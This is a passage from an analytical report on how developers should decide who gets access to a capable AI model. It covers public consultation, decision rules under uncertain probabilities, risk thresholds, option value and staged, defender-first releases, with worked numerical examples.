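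Deliberative polls come closer to showing what people would accept. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in a forum backed by six companies including Meta and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. In effect, they set a condition, which is more useful to a developer than a yes or no. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but does not identify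 any product or policy that Meta changed because of them.

An earlier Meta forum, on bullying and harassment on social media, shows how to measure whether deliberation changes opinions. In December 2022, nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries spent a weekend considering 56 proposals, each with arguments for and against. A matched control group of about the same size answered the same questionnaires over the same period without deliberating. The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of other events, such as a scandal in the news. If support for a proposal rose from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, deliberation would account for about 7 of the 12 points.

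*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 deliberation on a Colorado law about AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare. Stanford again used control groups, comparing 202 participants from across the United States with 273 people who did not deliberate, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 who did not. Groups this small can reveal only large effects. In a comparison of final answers alone, chance could explain a gap of up to about 9 percentage points between the national groups and 18 between the Colorado groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) also used a control group in a forum with Meta on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, and measured how much participants learned.

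None of these exercises asked the public who should have access to a particular model. A developer could use the same design to ask that question, but it can't treat the existing results as consent to a release.

### How consultations go wrong

The most basic failure is to consult people after making the decision. This is easy to detect by asking the organiser which options are still open and which responses would change the developer's choice. If the organiser can't answer, they are explaining a decision already made, which may be worth doing but shouldn't be called consultation. Another sign is a launch date that leaves no time to read the responses.

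Answers also depend on how questions are worded and which alternatives they offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with safeguards. These results are consistent, since people can reasonably prefer a ban to one alternative and not to the other, but a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, though wording alone does not explain the range because the questions described different policies.

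Broad questions can produce large majorities that give a developer little guidance. Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted or how much delay they would accept. An organiser can guard against this by describing the actual options, giving half the sample a different wording, and publishing both results.

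People don't complain about a consultation they never heard of, so absent groups are easy to miss. The organiser can count responses against each row of the table of affected groups, and should have someone interview any group that has none. The rules for taking part can also exclude those with the most to lose. OpenAI, for example, required its participants to read English. In a consultation on whether to allow fine-tuning, the same rule would shut out many of the non-English speakers whom a ban would hurt most.

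Secrecy before a launch is a serious obstacle to asking affected groups, because developers sometimes have good reasons for it. Telling thousands of people that a model can break into a common type of hospital software would also tell attackers where to look. But a developer can ask about values without revealing the model. Before the launch, it can ask the public break-even questions about hypothetical models and show the confidential test results to a small advisory group that includes people from hospitals and patients' associations. After the launch, it can publish what it asked, what the advisers recommended and whether it followed their advice. If it still refuses to publish these once the model is public, it is using secrecy as an excuse.

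### When groups still disagree

Even after a good consultation, large firms may want public access while small organisations want the window. The decision-maker should first find out why they disagree. If small organisations expect more attacks than large firms do, a test or a short trial may help. If both expect the same attacks but disagree about who should bear them, more evidence won't help, but different terms might. For example, small organisations might accept public access if large firms first paid for the small organisations' security updates.

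Averaging the answers is a poor way to settle what remains. Suppose patients make up 5% of a survey and all of them reject a release that everyone else supports. The result would be 95% in favour, even though everyone who would bear the harm objected. Averaging can also hide differences within the general public. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of all voters preferred a required government review of the most capable models to a voluntary one, but only 50% of those aged 18 to 34 did. The decision-maker should therefore see each group's answer separately, along with how much that group stands to gain or lose.

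Some people would go further and let a group that bears serious risk block a release. They argue that the group should have to consent to the risk. A doctor may not test a drug on an unwilling patient just because many others would benefit, and a hospital's patients never agreed to be exposed to a new hacking tool. A veto would also force developers to offer the group better terms, whereas they might ignore its comments.

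A veto on release does not protect everyone equally, because refusing access can also leave people exposed. For example, it could harm a clinic that needs the model to find flaws before attackers do. If patients may block the release, the clinic could fairly ask for a veto on withholding it, and if both used their vetoes, no option would be allowed. Giving many groups a veto also favours whatever happens by default. If ten groups each had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of one another, all ten would accept it only about 35% of the time. A group with a veto can also demand far more than its losses in return for agreement, or may be controlled by a spokesperson whose interests differ from its members'.

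These objections rule out a general veto, but not every right of refusal. Consent is practical when a developer's plan would expose a small, identifiable group to a serious risk, and the group can refuse without leaving others in similar danger. For example, a hospital should be able to refuse a trial of the model on its live network. A developer could not get this consent before releasing open weights, because the people who might be harmed live all over the world and cannot be identified in advance.

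For most access decisions, a right to delay is a better compromise. A group facing severe harm could require the developer to wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, consider a specific alternative and answer in writing. The delay should be too short for the group to use as a permanent block, and the developer should be able to shorten it if defenders urgently need the model. For open weights, the wait has to come before publication, because a successful objection afterwards would change nothing.

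Under any arrangement, someone will sometimes have to decide against a group's wishes. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, partly because companies may understate risks to stay below them. When the decision-maker overrules a group, they should record which group it was, its objection in words it would recognise, and what the developer will do for it instead.

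## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are doubtful

After testing a model, questioning experts and consulting the people affected, a decision-maker still has to choose who gets access. A decision rule is a procedure for making that choice from the evidence, such as taking the option with the best average result or the one whose worst result is least bad. When the probabilities are doubtful, reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same figures.

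In an invented example, a developer has four options for a model that finds software flaws. The model's danger may turn out to be low, moderate or high. Each entry in the table is the benefit minus the harm to everyone affected, after applying any equity weights. Withholding the model does slightly worse as the danger rises because defenders go without it while some attackers find substitutes.

| Option | Low danger (70%) | Moderate danger (25%) | High danger (5%) | Expected value |
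|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 100 | 20 | −1,000 | 25 |
| Public hosted access | 80 | 30 | −300 | 48.5 |
| Defender-first window | 50 | 40 | −40 | 43 |
| Withholding | 0 | −5 | −10 | −1.75 |

The expected value is the average result, with each state counted in proportion to its probability. For hosted access, it is 0.7 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 − 0.05 × 300, or 48.5, the highest of the four. Other rules give other answers:

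| Rule | What the decision-maker compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average results | Public hosted access (48.5) |
| Maximax | Best results | Open weights (100) |
| Maximin | Worst results | Withholding (−10) |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfalls from the best choice in hindsight | Defender-first window (50) |

Every option is best under one of these rules, so a developer that chose its rule after seeing the table could defend whatever it already wanted to do. It should choose the rule and write down its reasons before it has the estimates.

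### How far expected value depends on the probabilities

Expected value uses more of the table than the other three rules, because every entry and every probability affects the result. Someone who makes many decisions of similar size, with accurate probabilities, will do better in the long run with this rule than with any of the others. That argument is weaker for a decision that nobody can repeat or undo, and it fails if the probabilities are badly wrong.

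The developer can check how wrong they would have to be. Suppose the probability of high danger changes while low and moderate danger keep their ratio of 70 to 25. If the danger is not high, hosted access is worth about 19.5 units more than the window on average. If it is high, hosted access is worth 260 units less. With *p* as the probability of high danger, hosted access is better as long as 19.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 260*p*, which means until *p* reaches about 7%. The same calculation for the other pairs gives a range for each option:

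| Probability of high danger | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Open weights |
| 1.7% to 7% | Public hosted access |
| 7% to 62% | Defender-first window |
| Above 62% | Withholding |

In the earlier pooling example, the expert who answered 1% would therefore choose open weights, the one who answered 5% would choose hosted access, and the one who answered 30% would choose the window. If their answers are pooled, the choice can still depend on the pooling method. The geometric mean of the odds gives 5.8%, which leads to hosted access, while the arithmetic mean gives 12%, which leads to the window.

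However, choosing the window loses about 3 units of expected value if 5.8% is right, whereas choosing hosted access loses about 14 if 12% is right. A developer that can't decide between the two pooling methods therefore has some reason to prefer the window.

The entries in the table can be as doubtful as the probabilities. If hosted access to a highly dangerous model would do 600 units of harm instead of 300, the window would become the better choice once the probability that the model is highly dangerous passed 3.4%, so the original estimate of 5% would no longer support hosted access. A developer should therefore vary the size of the harm as well as its probability.

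### Rules that use no probabilities

*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* credits maximin to the mathematician Abraham Wald, who adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory. In a game against a hostile opponent, it makes sense to prepare for their best move. Wald applied the same reasoning to uncertainty, treating nature as the opponent.

Maximin minimizes the worst possible loss without requiring probability estimates, but it ignores everything except that loss. In the example, withholding gives up 50 units in low danger and 45 in moderate danger to save 30 in high danger. Maximin would still require the developer to withhold the model if the window were worth 50,000 units in low danger. Attackers' hostility is not a reason to use maximin here, because attackers do not choose how capable the model is and the table can already allow for their best efforts in each state.

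The answer also depends on what the analyst assumes about withholding. If attackers could soon use a similar model from another developer, leaving defenders unprepared might mean a loss of 50 units instead of 10 if danger is high. Maximin would then favour the window.

An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best choice for that state, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The window is 50 units worse than open weights, the best choice in low danger, and 30 units worse than withholding, the best choice in high danger. In moderate danger, the window is the best choice. Its largest regret is therefore 50, compared with 990 for open weights, 290 for hosted access and 100 for withholding.

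TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend this rule for elected decision-makers, who may have to justify their choices afterwards. An official who chose the window could tell both critics of caution and victims of an attack how much better any other choice would have been. Unlike maximin, the rule counts lost benefits as well as harms, which makes it useful when developers can err by granting too little access or too much.

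The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody wants can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose someone adds a fifth option, publishing the weights with all the training data and none of the safeguards, worth 400 in low danger, 0 in moderate danger and −5,000 in high danger. Its largest regret is 4,990, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best possible result in low danger to 400, which raises the largest regret to 350 for the window and only 320 for hosted access. The rule now selects hosted access instead of the window, although the values of both are unchanged. Anyone using minimax regret should therefore fix the list of serious options in advance and check whether removing one changes the answer.

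### The Hurwicz rule and the limits of ignorance

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and maximax that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. If the best and worst results count equally, open weights score −450, hosted access −110, the window 5 and withholding −5, so the window is best.

Withholding is best if the weight on the best result is below 37.5%, the window is best from there to about 90%, hosted access from about 90% to 97%, and open weights above that. Someone who claims to know nothing about the probabilities but still wants hosted access is giving its best result about nine times as much weight as its worst. They should either accept that they are very optimistic or admit that they have some idea of the probabilities.

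The weight is hard to justify because it describes a person's attitude and no evidence can correct it. The rule also ignores every result between the best and the worst. Hosted access would get the same score if it caused a loss of 290 units in moderate danger instead of a gain of 30, even though moderate danger is five times as likely as high danger.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why it is hard to repair this flaw without using probabilities. Hurwicz proved that a decision-maker must ignore the middle results if their preferences meet four conditions:

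- The preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and an option that is better in every state is better overall.
- Only the results matter, and not which state produces which result.
- If two options each have the same result in two states, merging those states does not change the preference between them.

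The proof compares two options across three states. The first has results of 80, 80 and −300, and the second has −300, −300 and 80. Neither option's result changes between the first two states, so the decision-maker can merge those states, leaving 80 and −300 for the first option and −300 and 80 for the second. These are the same results in a different order, so the options are equally good. Reordering the second option's three results then shows that 80, 80, −300 is as good as 80, −300, −300. Hosted access, with 80, 30 and −300, lies between them, so it must be equally good.

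The four conditions come close to contradicting common sense. Many people would add that an option is better overall if it is better in one state and no worse in any other. By that principle, 80, 80, −300 is better than 80, −300, −300, which contradicts the proof. Kenneth Arrow later helped Hurwicz tidy up the theorem, and they published it in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. *Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, compares several such rules by the conditions they satisfy.

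A developer should usually reject the third condition. It makes sense only for someone who has no reason to think one state more likely than another, and developers are rarely in that position. Test results and expert judgment may not establish whether the probability of high danger is 5% or 12%, but they can often show that high danger is less likely than low danger, and the decision should take that into account even though it is imprecise.

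Treating all the states as equally likely doesn't solve the problem either, because the result depends on how the analyst divides them. In the example, this rule would favour the window, but if the analyst split low danger into ten separate states, it would favour hosted access. The condition about merging states is meant to prevent this.

### Sets of probabilities

A decision-maker can instead compare the options at every probability that the evidence leaves plausible. If those probabilities run from 2% to 6%, hosted access has the highest expected value across the range, so the developer doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. If they run from 1% to 30%, as the three experts' answers do, no single option is best across the range. The developer can still rule out withholding, because the window is better than withholding at every probability in the range.

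One way to choose among the remaining options is to compare their lowest expected values across the range of plausible probabilities. These all occur at a probability of 30%, and are about −245 for open weights, −43 for hosted access and 21 for the window, so the window is best by this rule. The rule is less extreme than maximin because it assumes the worst plausible probability rather than certain disaster.

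The method reflects how little people know, but the estimates at the ends of the range can decide the result. If a fourth expert answered 70%, the window's lowest expected value would fall to about −14, and withholding, at about −7, would be best. The organiser therefore needs a reason for including each extreme estimate. A wide range can also leave the developer with a shortlist instead of a single option. The shortlist may still be useful, since it shows that the remaining disagreement is about how much caution to apply.

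### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with the options. Analysts test each one against many possible futures, identify the assumptions under which it would fail, and then try to improve the options. NTIA suggested this kind of scenario planning for managing deep uncertainty about AI, along with repeated checks of the values behind a decision and plans with dates for re-evaluation. It referred to RAND's earlier work on planning water supplies.

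A small version of the analysis shows how far each option falls short of the highest expected value as the probability of high danger changes:

| Probability of high danger | Open weights | Public hosted access | Defender-first window | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 5 | 21.7 | 69.6 |
| 5% | 23.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 50.3 |
| 12% | 87.4 | 14.1 | 0 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 265.9 | 64.4 | 0 | 25.1 |

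Suppose the developer will accept any option within 25 units of the best. Only the window meets that standard in all four cases. Hosted access meets it until the probability of high danger reaches about 16%.

The estimate that the window loses only 40 units in high danger assumes that defenders fix their systems before attackers get the model. If defenders are slow and the loss is more than about 157 units, hosted access is better than the window when the probability of high danger is 12%. The developer would then learn more from measuring how fast hospitals install updates than from asking the experts for probabilities again.

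Robust decision making takes more time and skill than the other rules. Analysts also choose which futures to test and what counts as success, so they can build their own preferences into the answer without noticing.

### Commey's scan of 2,048 settings

Commey's comparison of release policies shows how much those choices matter. He compared controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open-weight release, immediate open-weight release with safeguards, and release with minimal restrictions. He varied 13 inputs at once, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how much damage opportunistic misuse does, and how fast defenders deploy the model. He used a formula to spread 2,048 combinations of input values evenly across the ranges he had chosen, and recorded which policy gave the best result for each combination.

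| Policy | Share of settings in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The window was best in 642 settings, but in 118 of them it led by less than 0.01 units, compared with a typical lead of 0.227 across all the settings.

Commey then repeated the scan with narrower and wider ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of settings with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. The share for open weights with minimal restrictions rose from 0.5% to 10.6%. Open weights with safeguards had the largest share each time, but with the wide ranges it led controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%.

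The 43.6% figure for releasing open weights with safeguards is a share of settings, and Commey says such shares have no meaning as probabilities. Reading it as the chance that this policy is right would mean treating every combination in the chosen ranges as equally likely, which nobody has evidence for.

The scan is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access rose, but only from 25.3% to 12.9% as attackers were assumed to find substitutes faster. The share for open weights with safeguards rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as the contribution of many independent defenders became more valuable. Anyone trying to settle an argument between two of these policies should therefore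 try to measure misuse, the benefits of wider access and the value of defensive work, as well as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

### Fixed risk thresholds

A fixed threshold excludes any option whose risk is above a set limit, whatever its benefits. For example, the developer might refuse any option with more than a 1% chance of a net loss over 250 units. If the probability of high danger is 5%, this rule excludes open weights and hosted access. The developer can then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value, which is the window. Its expected value is 5.5 units lower than that of hosted access.

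Thresholds are easy to explain, and if a developer publishes them in advance, outsiders can check whether it kept to them. They also make it harder to rationalize a release just before a launch. A threshold that applied to all developers could prevent some inconsistencies between them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but nobody could tell without common limits and tests.

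A threshold also means that a small change in the estimated probability can sharply change the decision. In the example, if the probability of high danger is 0.9%, all four options are allowed and open weights are best, with an expected value of about 69. At 1.1%, the threshold rules out both open weights and hosted access, and the best remaining option is the window, with an expected value of about 46. No existing test could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

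Many thresholds apply to a model's capability or the computing power used to train it, because these are easier to measure than harm. Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if attackers already have a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can deploy one faster. The guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects that exemptions for cheap or small models leave developers with unclear liability once a model exceeds an arbitrary limit.

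Crossing a capability threshold is therefore a good reason to begin a full review, but a limit on estimated harm is a better basis for refusing an option. The developer also has to say how it will treat a range of estimates that includes the limit. It could require the whole range to be below the limit, or only the pooled estimate.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Under the precautionary principle, people should sometimes act against a danger before they have proved it exists. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes its strongest forms, which put the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

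Sunstein objects that a rule like this gives no direction. Regulating and not regulating both create risks, so the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. In the table, every option has a negative result in at least one state. Open weights could help attackers, but withholding the model could leave a hospital unable to find a flaw in time. People can follow the strong principle only by ignoring some of the risks. An opponent of release might count the attacks that the model makes possible but not the attacks that it would have prevented.

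This is a good argument against the strong version, but not against all precaution. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the weak version applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not reverse the burden of proof. If "serious" means a net loss of more than 250 units, open weights and hosted access need special justification, while the window and withholding do not. This gives the developer some direction because only some of the options could cause a loss that large. If all of them could, the paralysis would return.

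A narrower version uses maximin only under three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls described: there are no reliable probabilities, the alternatives have outcomes that nobody could accept, and the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees. The example does not meet these conditions for withholding, because the window offers substantial gains and its worst result of −40 may well be acceptable.

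Precaution can also be proportionate, like insurance. Moving from hosted access to the window lowers expected value by 5.5 units and reduces the largest possible loss by 260. Moving from the window to withholding lowers expected value by another 44.75 units and reduces the largest possible loss by only 30. Because the first move gives up far less expected value for each unit of protection, a developer could defend it without having to accept the second.

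Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, prefers cost-benefit balancing. This makes people consider the harm done by caution, which the strong precautionary principle leaves out. But the balance depends on the same doubtful probabilities, so it does not replace the methods for dealing with a range of probabilities. Proportionate precaution works best as an addition to a cost-benefit comparison, with the drawbacks of each safeguard stated openly.

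### Two views of open weights

Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered approach, in which developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. They stress that nobody can recall published weights, and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. They don't think the lack of a catastrophe so far is evidence of safety, since capabilities are advancing quickly and people may discover that a model was too dangerous only after someone misuses it.

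They expect open access to remain suitable for most models. For more dangerous models with clear scientific value, they suggest giving the weights only to verified researchers, as medical databases do with genetic records, or letting researchers use the model in a controlled environment without access to the weights. They say a developer that cannot release a model safely must not release it at all, and they accept that this could leave most of the world without access to some models.

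The essay in AI Frontiers starts from the opposite default, that developers should be free to publish powerful models unless the models pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It argues that people who want a restriction should provide evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence. The essay cites a 2025 international review of AI safety that found wide disagreement about loss of control and no clear answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cyberspace.

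The essay also argues that others can reduce the danger after a release. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix flaws, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. Keeping the best models closed, it argues, would create a "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect the tools, adapt them, or keep their own data private.

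These views differ most when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of a threshold. In the example, open weights have a higher expected value than hosted access only if the probability of high danger is below 1.7%, and the experts' estimates range from 1% to 30%. The developer would keep the weights closed under Özcan and colleagues' default because it can't show that the probability is below 1.7%, but it could publish them under the essay's default because it can't confidently show that the probability is higher.

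The essay is right that weak evidence should count for less than strong evidence. But low confidence in an estimate is not a reason to treat the danger as zero. An expert who answers 5% with little confidence may believe the true figure could be 1% or 30%, and the higher figure would change the decision far more. The estimate should fall only if there is reason to think similar estimates are usually too high, such as the forecasters' poor record in predicting how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

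Many arguments for restriction leave out what users lose by depending on the developer, but a developer can add this loss to the table. Suppose it reduces the value of both hosted access and the window by the same amount in every state. At a 5% probability of high danger, open weights become the best option only if the loss is more than 23.5 units, almost half the expected value of hosted access. At 12%, no loss would be large enough, because open weights would still be worse than withholding the model. A supporter of open weights who accepts the 5% estimate could try to show that the loss is above 23.5 units, for example by measuring what clinics lose when they cannot adapt a model or run it on their own computers.

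Some of the essay's evidence also needs rechecking. Its claim that the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage dates from August 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The two sides disagree less about what to do before a release. The essay accepts that governments could require the most advanced developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. Özcan and colleagues want similar tests, with common standards. Both sides could therefore support collecting the evidence, even though they would act differently if it were inconclusive.

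For open weights, the default should be closer to Özcan and colleagues' when a severe, irreversible loss is plausible and hosted access would provide most of the benefit. The essay's default is more reasonable when the model adds little to what people can already download, or when hosted access would exclude many people who need the model.

### Which rule fits which decision

Expected value is the best rule for decisions that a developer makes repeatedly, with good data and losses it can limit, such as how strictly to filter routine requests. It is also enough for a larger decision if the same option is best for every plausible probability and size of harm.

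If the best option changes within the plausible range, the developer should compare how much could be lost if each option turns out to be the wrong choice. Minimax regret works well for this when there are only a few serious options and people will judge the decision afterwards. Ranking options by their lowest expected value in the range is better when the main concern is a large loss and the experts can defend the ends of that range. If many uncertain assumptions interact and there is time to model them, robust decision making can show which ones to investigate.

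A fixed threshold is suitable when a loss would be catastrophic and irreversible, as it could be with open weights. The developer should use the threshold to rule out options, then choose among the rest by expected value. The threshold should also apply to the harm that refusing access could cause, so that it does not simply favour refusal.

Maximin should be used only when nobody has a sound basis for any range of probabilities, some options could be disastrous, and choosing a safer option means giving up little. The Hurwicz rule is more useful for showing how optimistic someone is than for choosing an option. Maximax has no good use in access decisions because it ignores every harm.

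In the worked example, the experts' range of 1% to 30% includes two thresholds, and a large loss is plausible. The defender-first window is the best choice under minimax regret, the lowest expected value and the fixed threshold of 1%. A developer that still prefers hosted access should be able to explain why it trusts a probability below 7%, using evidence from someone who does not profit from the release.

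## Using staged access to gain information and time

The decision rules in the worked example treat access as a single decision, but a developer can often give limited access first and decide on the rest later. This may give the developer information about the model and defenders time to prepare, though either can happen without the other. For example, a company can learn a lot from a trial without any hospital becoming better protected.

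### What information is worth

In the payoff table, public hosted access had the highest expected value, 48.5 units. If the developer could learn exactly how dangerous the model is before choosing, it would publish the weights in low danger (100 units), open a defender-first window in moderate danger (40) and withhold the model in high danger (−10). Its expected value would then be 0.7 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 − 0.05 × 10, or 79.5 units. Perfect information would therefore add 31 units, and a developer should never choose a test or a delay whose only purpose is to learn if it would reduce expected value by more than that.

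Most of this value comes from learning whether the danger is high. A developer that learned only this would withhold the model if the danger was high and publish the weights otherwise. The average would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 0.05 × 10, or 74.5 units, which is 26 more than with hosted access. Also learning whether the danger was low or moderate would add only 5 units.

Real tests add much less value than a perfect one would. The imperfect test from the earlier example detects a dangerous model 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. A positive result would raise the probability of high danger from 5% to 24% and make the window the best option. A negative result would lower it to 2.3%, but hosted access would still be the best option, because open weights are best only below 1.7%. The test raises the expected value by about 6 units, less than a quarter of what a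 perfect answer to the same question would add.

### Why a reversible step is worth more

Information has value only if the developer can still act on it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applies this idea to building on wild land. If people may later learn how valuable a wilderness is, leaving it alone has extra value today, because they can still build on it afterwards but can't restore it once they have built. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn.

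The payoff table can show the size of the effect. Suppose benefits and harms build up evenly over the period, and the developer will learn whether the danger is high a quarter of the way through. If it publishes the weights immediately, it learns this too late to change its decision, and the expected value stays at 25. If it starts with the defender-first window and then takes the best option given what it has learned, the expected value is a quarter of 43 plus three quarters of 74.5, or about 66.6.

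If the developer started with the window but learned nothing, it would switch to hosted access and end up with about 47.1 units. Learning therefore adds 19.5 units, while waiting loses 1.4 units compared with hosted access throughout. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value measures only the value of learning, here 19.5 units, while another common definition of option value measures the net gain, here about 18.1. Having the information on the first day would have been worth 26 units. This fits Hanemann's (1989) finding, in *Information and the concept of option value*, that option value can't exceed the value of information when the choice is all or nothing.

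Starting with hosted access would do slightly better, at 68 units, if it revealed the same information just as quickly. But if the danger turned out to be high, the first quarter would bring a loss of 75 units under hosted access and 10 under the window.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain results with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later.

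In access decisions, the more common exception is that waiting also does permanent harm. If attackers shut down a hospital whose staff could have used the model to prevent it, giving them access later can't undo the harm. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if it causes more than about 18 units of loss not counted in the table.

### A two-stage policy

A developer may not choose the right first stage by itself, because much of the harm falls on others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) works out what a regulator should do about this. In its model, each user benefits from a new AI system but also imposes some harm on everyone else. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and the developer expects it to be smaller than the regulator does. A beta test, which releases the system to a limited number of people, may reveal how large the harm is.

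The regulator first compares the expected benefit to one more user with the expected harm that user would do to everyone. If the benefit is larger, it allows a full release. If the harm is larger, it allows only a test with a capped number of users. After the test, it repeats the comparison with the new information and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The model also gives the size of the test:

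*m* = κ × (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here *N* is the population, and κ is the number of testers that guarantees an answer. A smaller test, with *m* testers, produces an answer with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where α is below 1. Λ is the expected future gain per person from learning, divided by the expected net harm from one more tester now. In an invented case with *N* = 1,000,000, κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 testers, who would have a 50% chance of producing an answer. If learning were twice as valuable (Λ = 0.02), the regulator should allow all 10,000.

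Economists usually suggest a tax on harm instead, and one version charges the developer after the harm happens. Suppose a release would earn a developer 100 units and do 500 units of harm to others if the model is dangerous. A regulator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous expects 150 units of harm and would refuse the release. A developer who thinks the chance is 10% expects a bill of 50 units and releases the model. The tax works only if both have the same beliefs, and even then the developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company has.

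The regulator could instead tax each test in advance for its expected harm, but the right tax also depends on how much the developer expects to gain from the test, which the regulator can't observe. If the tax depended on what developers said they believed, they would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to lower it. A single rate would be wrong for most developers. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator can enforce it without knowing what developers believe.

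The policy is optimal only given the regulator's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator would restrict access too much even if it followed the policy. The first release must also be reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues find that otherwise the two stages become a single decision to allow the release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. A developer that wants to publish weights can keep both stages by offering hosted access first.

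In the model, each tester does as much harm as any other user, but real developers usually begin with people they trust. Suppose 50 vetted partners use an AI model for two months without misusing it. After those 100 partner-months, the monthly rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the result gives almost no evidence about criminals, who were not in the test. A trial with trusted defenders can show which flaws the AI model finds and how quickly people fix them. To learn about misuse, the developer also needs red-teaming and then a wider hosted stage with good monitoring.

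### A game about when to release

Staged access may be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it, because defenders can use the time. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and announces how many weeks the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once, or impose an embargo so that neither gets it.

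The other two then race over a few software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each player tries one step a week, and the probability of success comes from the panel of language-model personas described earlier. An attacker with an exploit does one unit of damage a week, multiplied by the share of users without the patch. After the patch ships, that share falls by about 11 percentage points a week, reaching zero after nine weeks.

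The panel's estimates explain why the window helps. If a step has probability κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these average times:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

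Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker has fewer steps, and its lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Only the gap in the last row puts the defender ahead. In the full game, as the model both sides share improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's result barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's result improves to −9.47.

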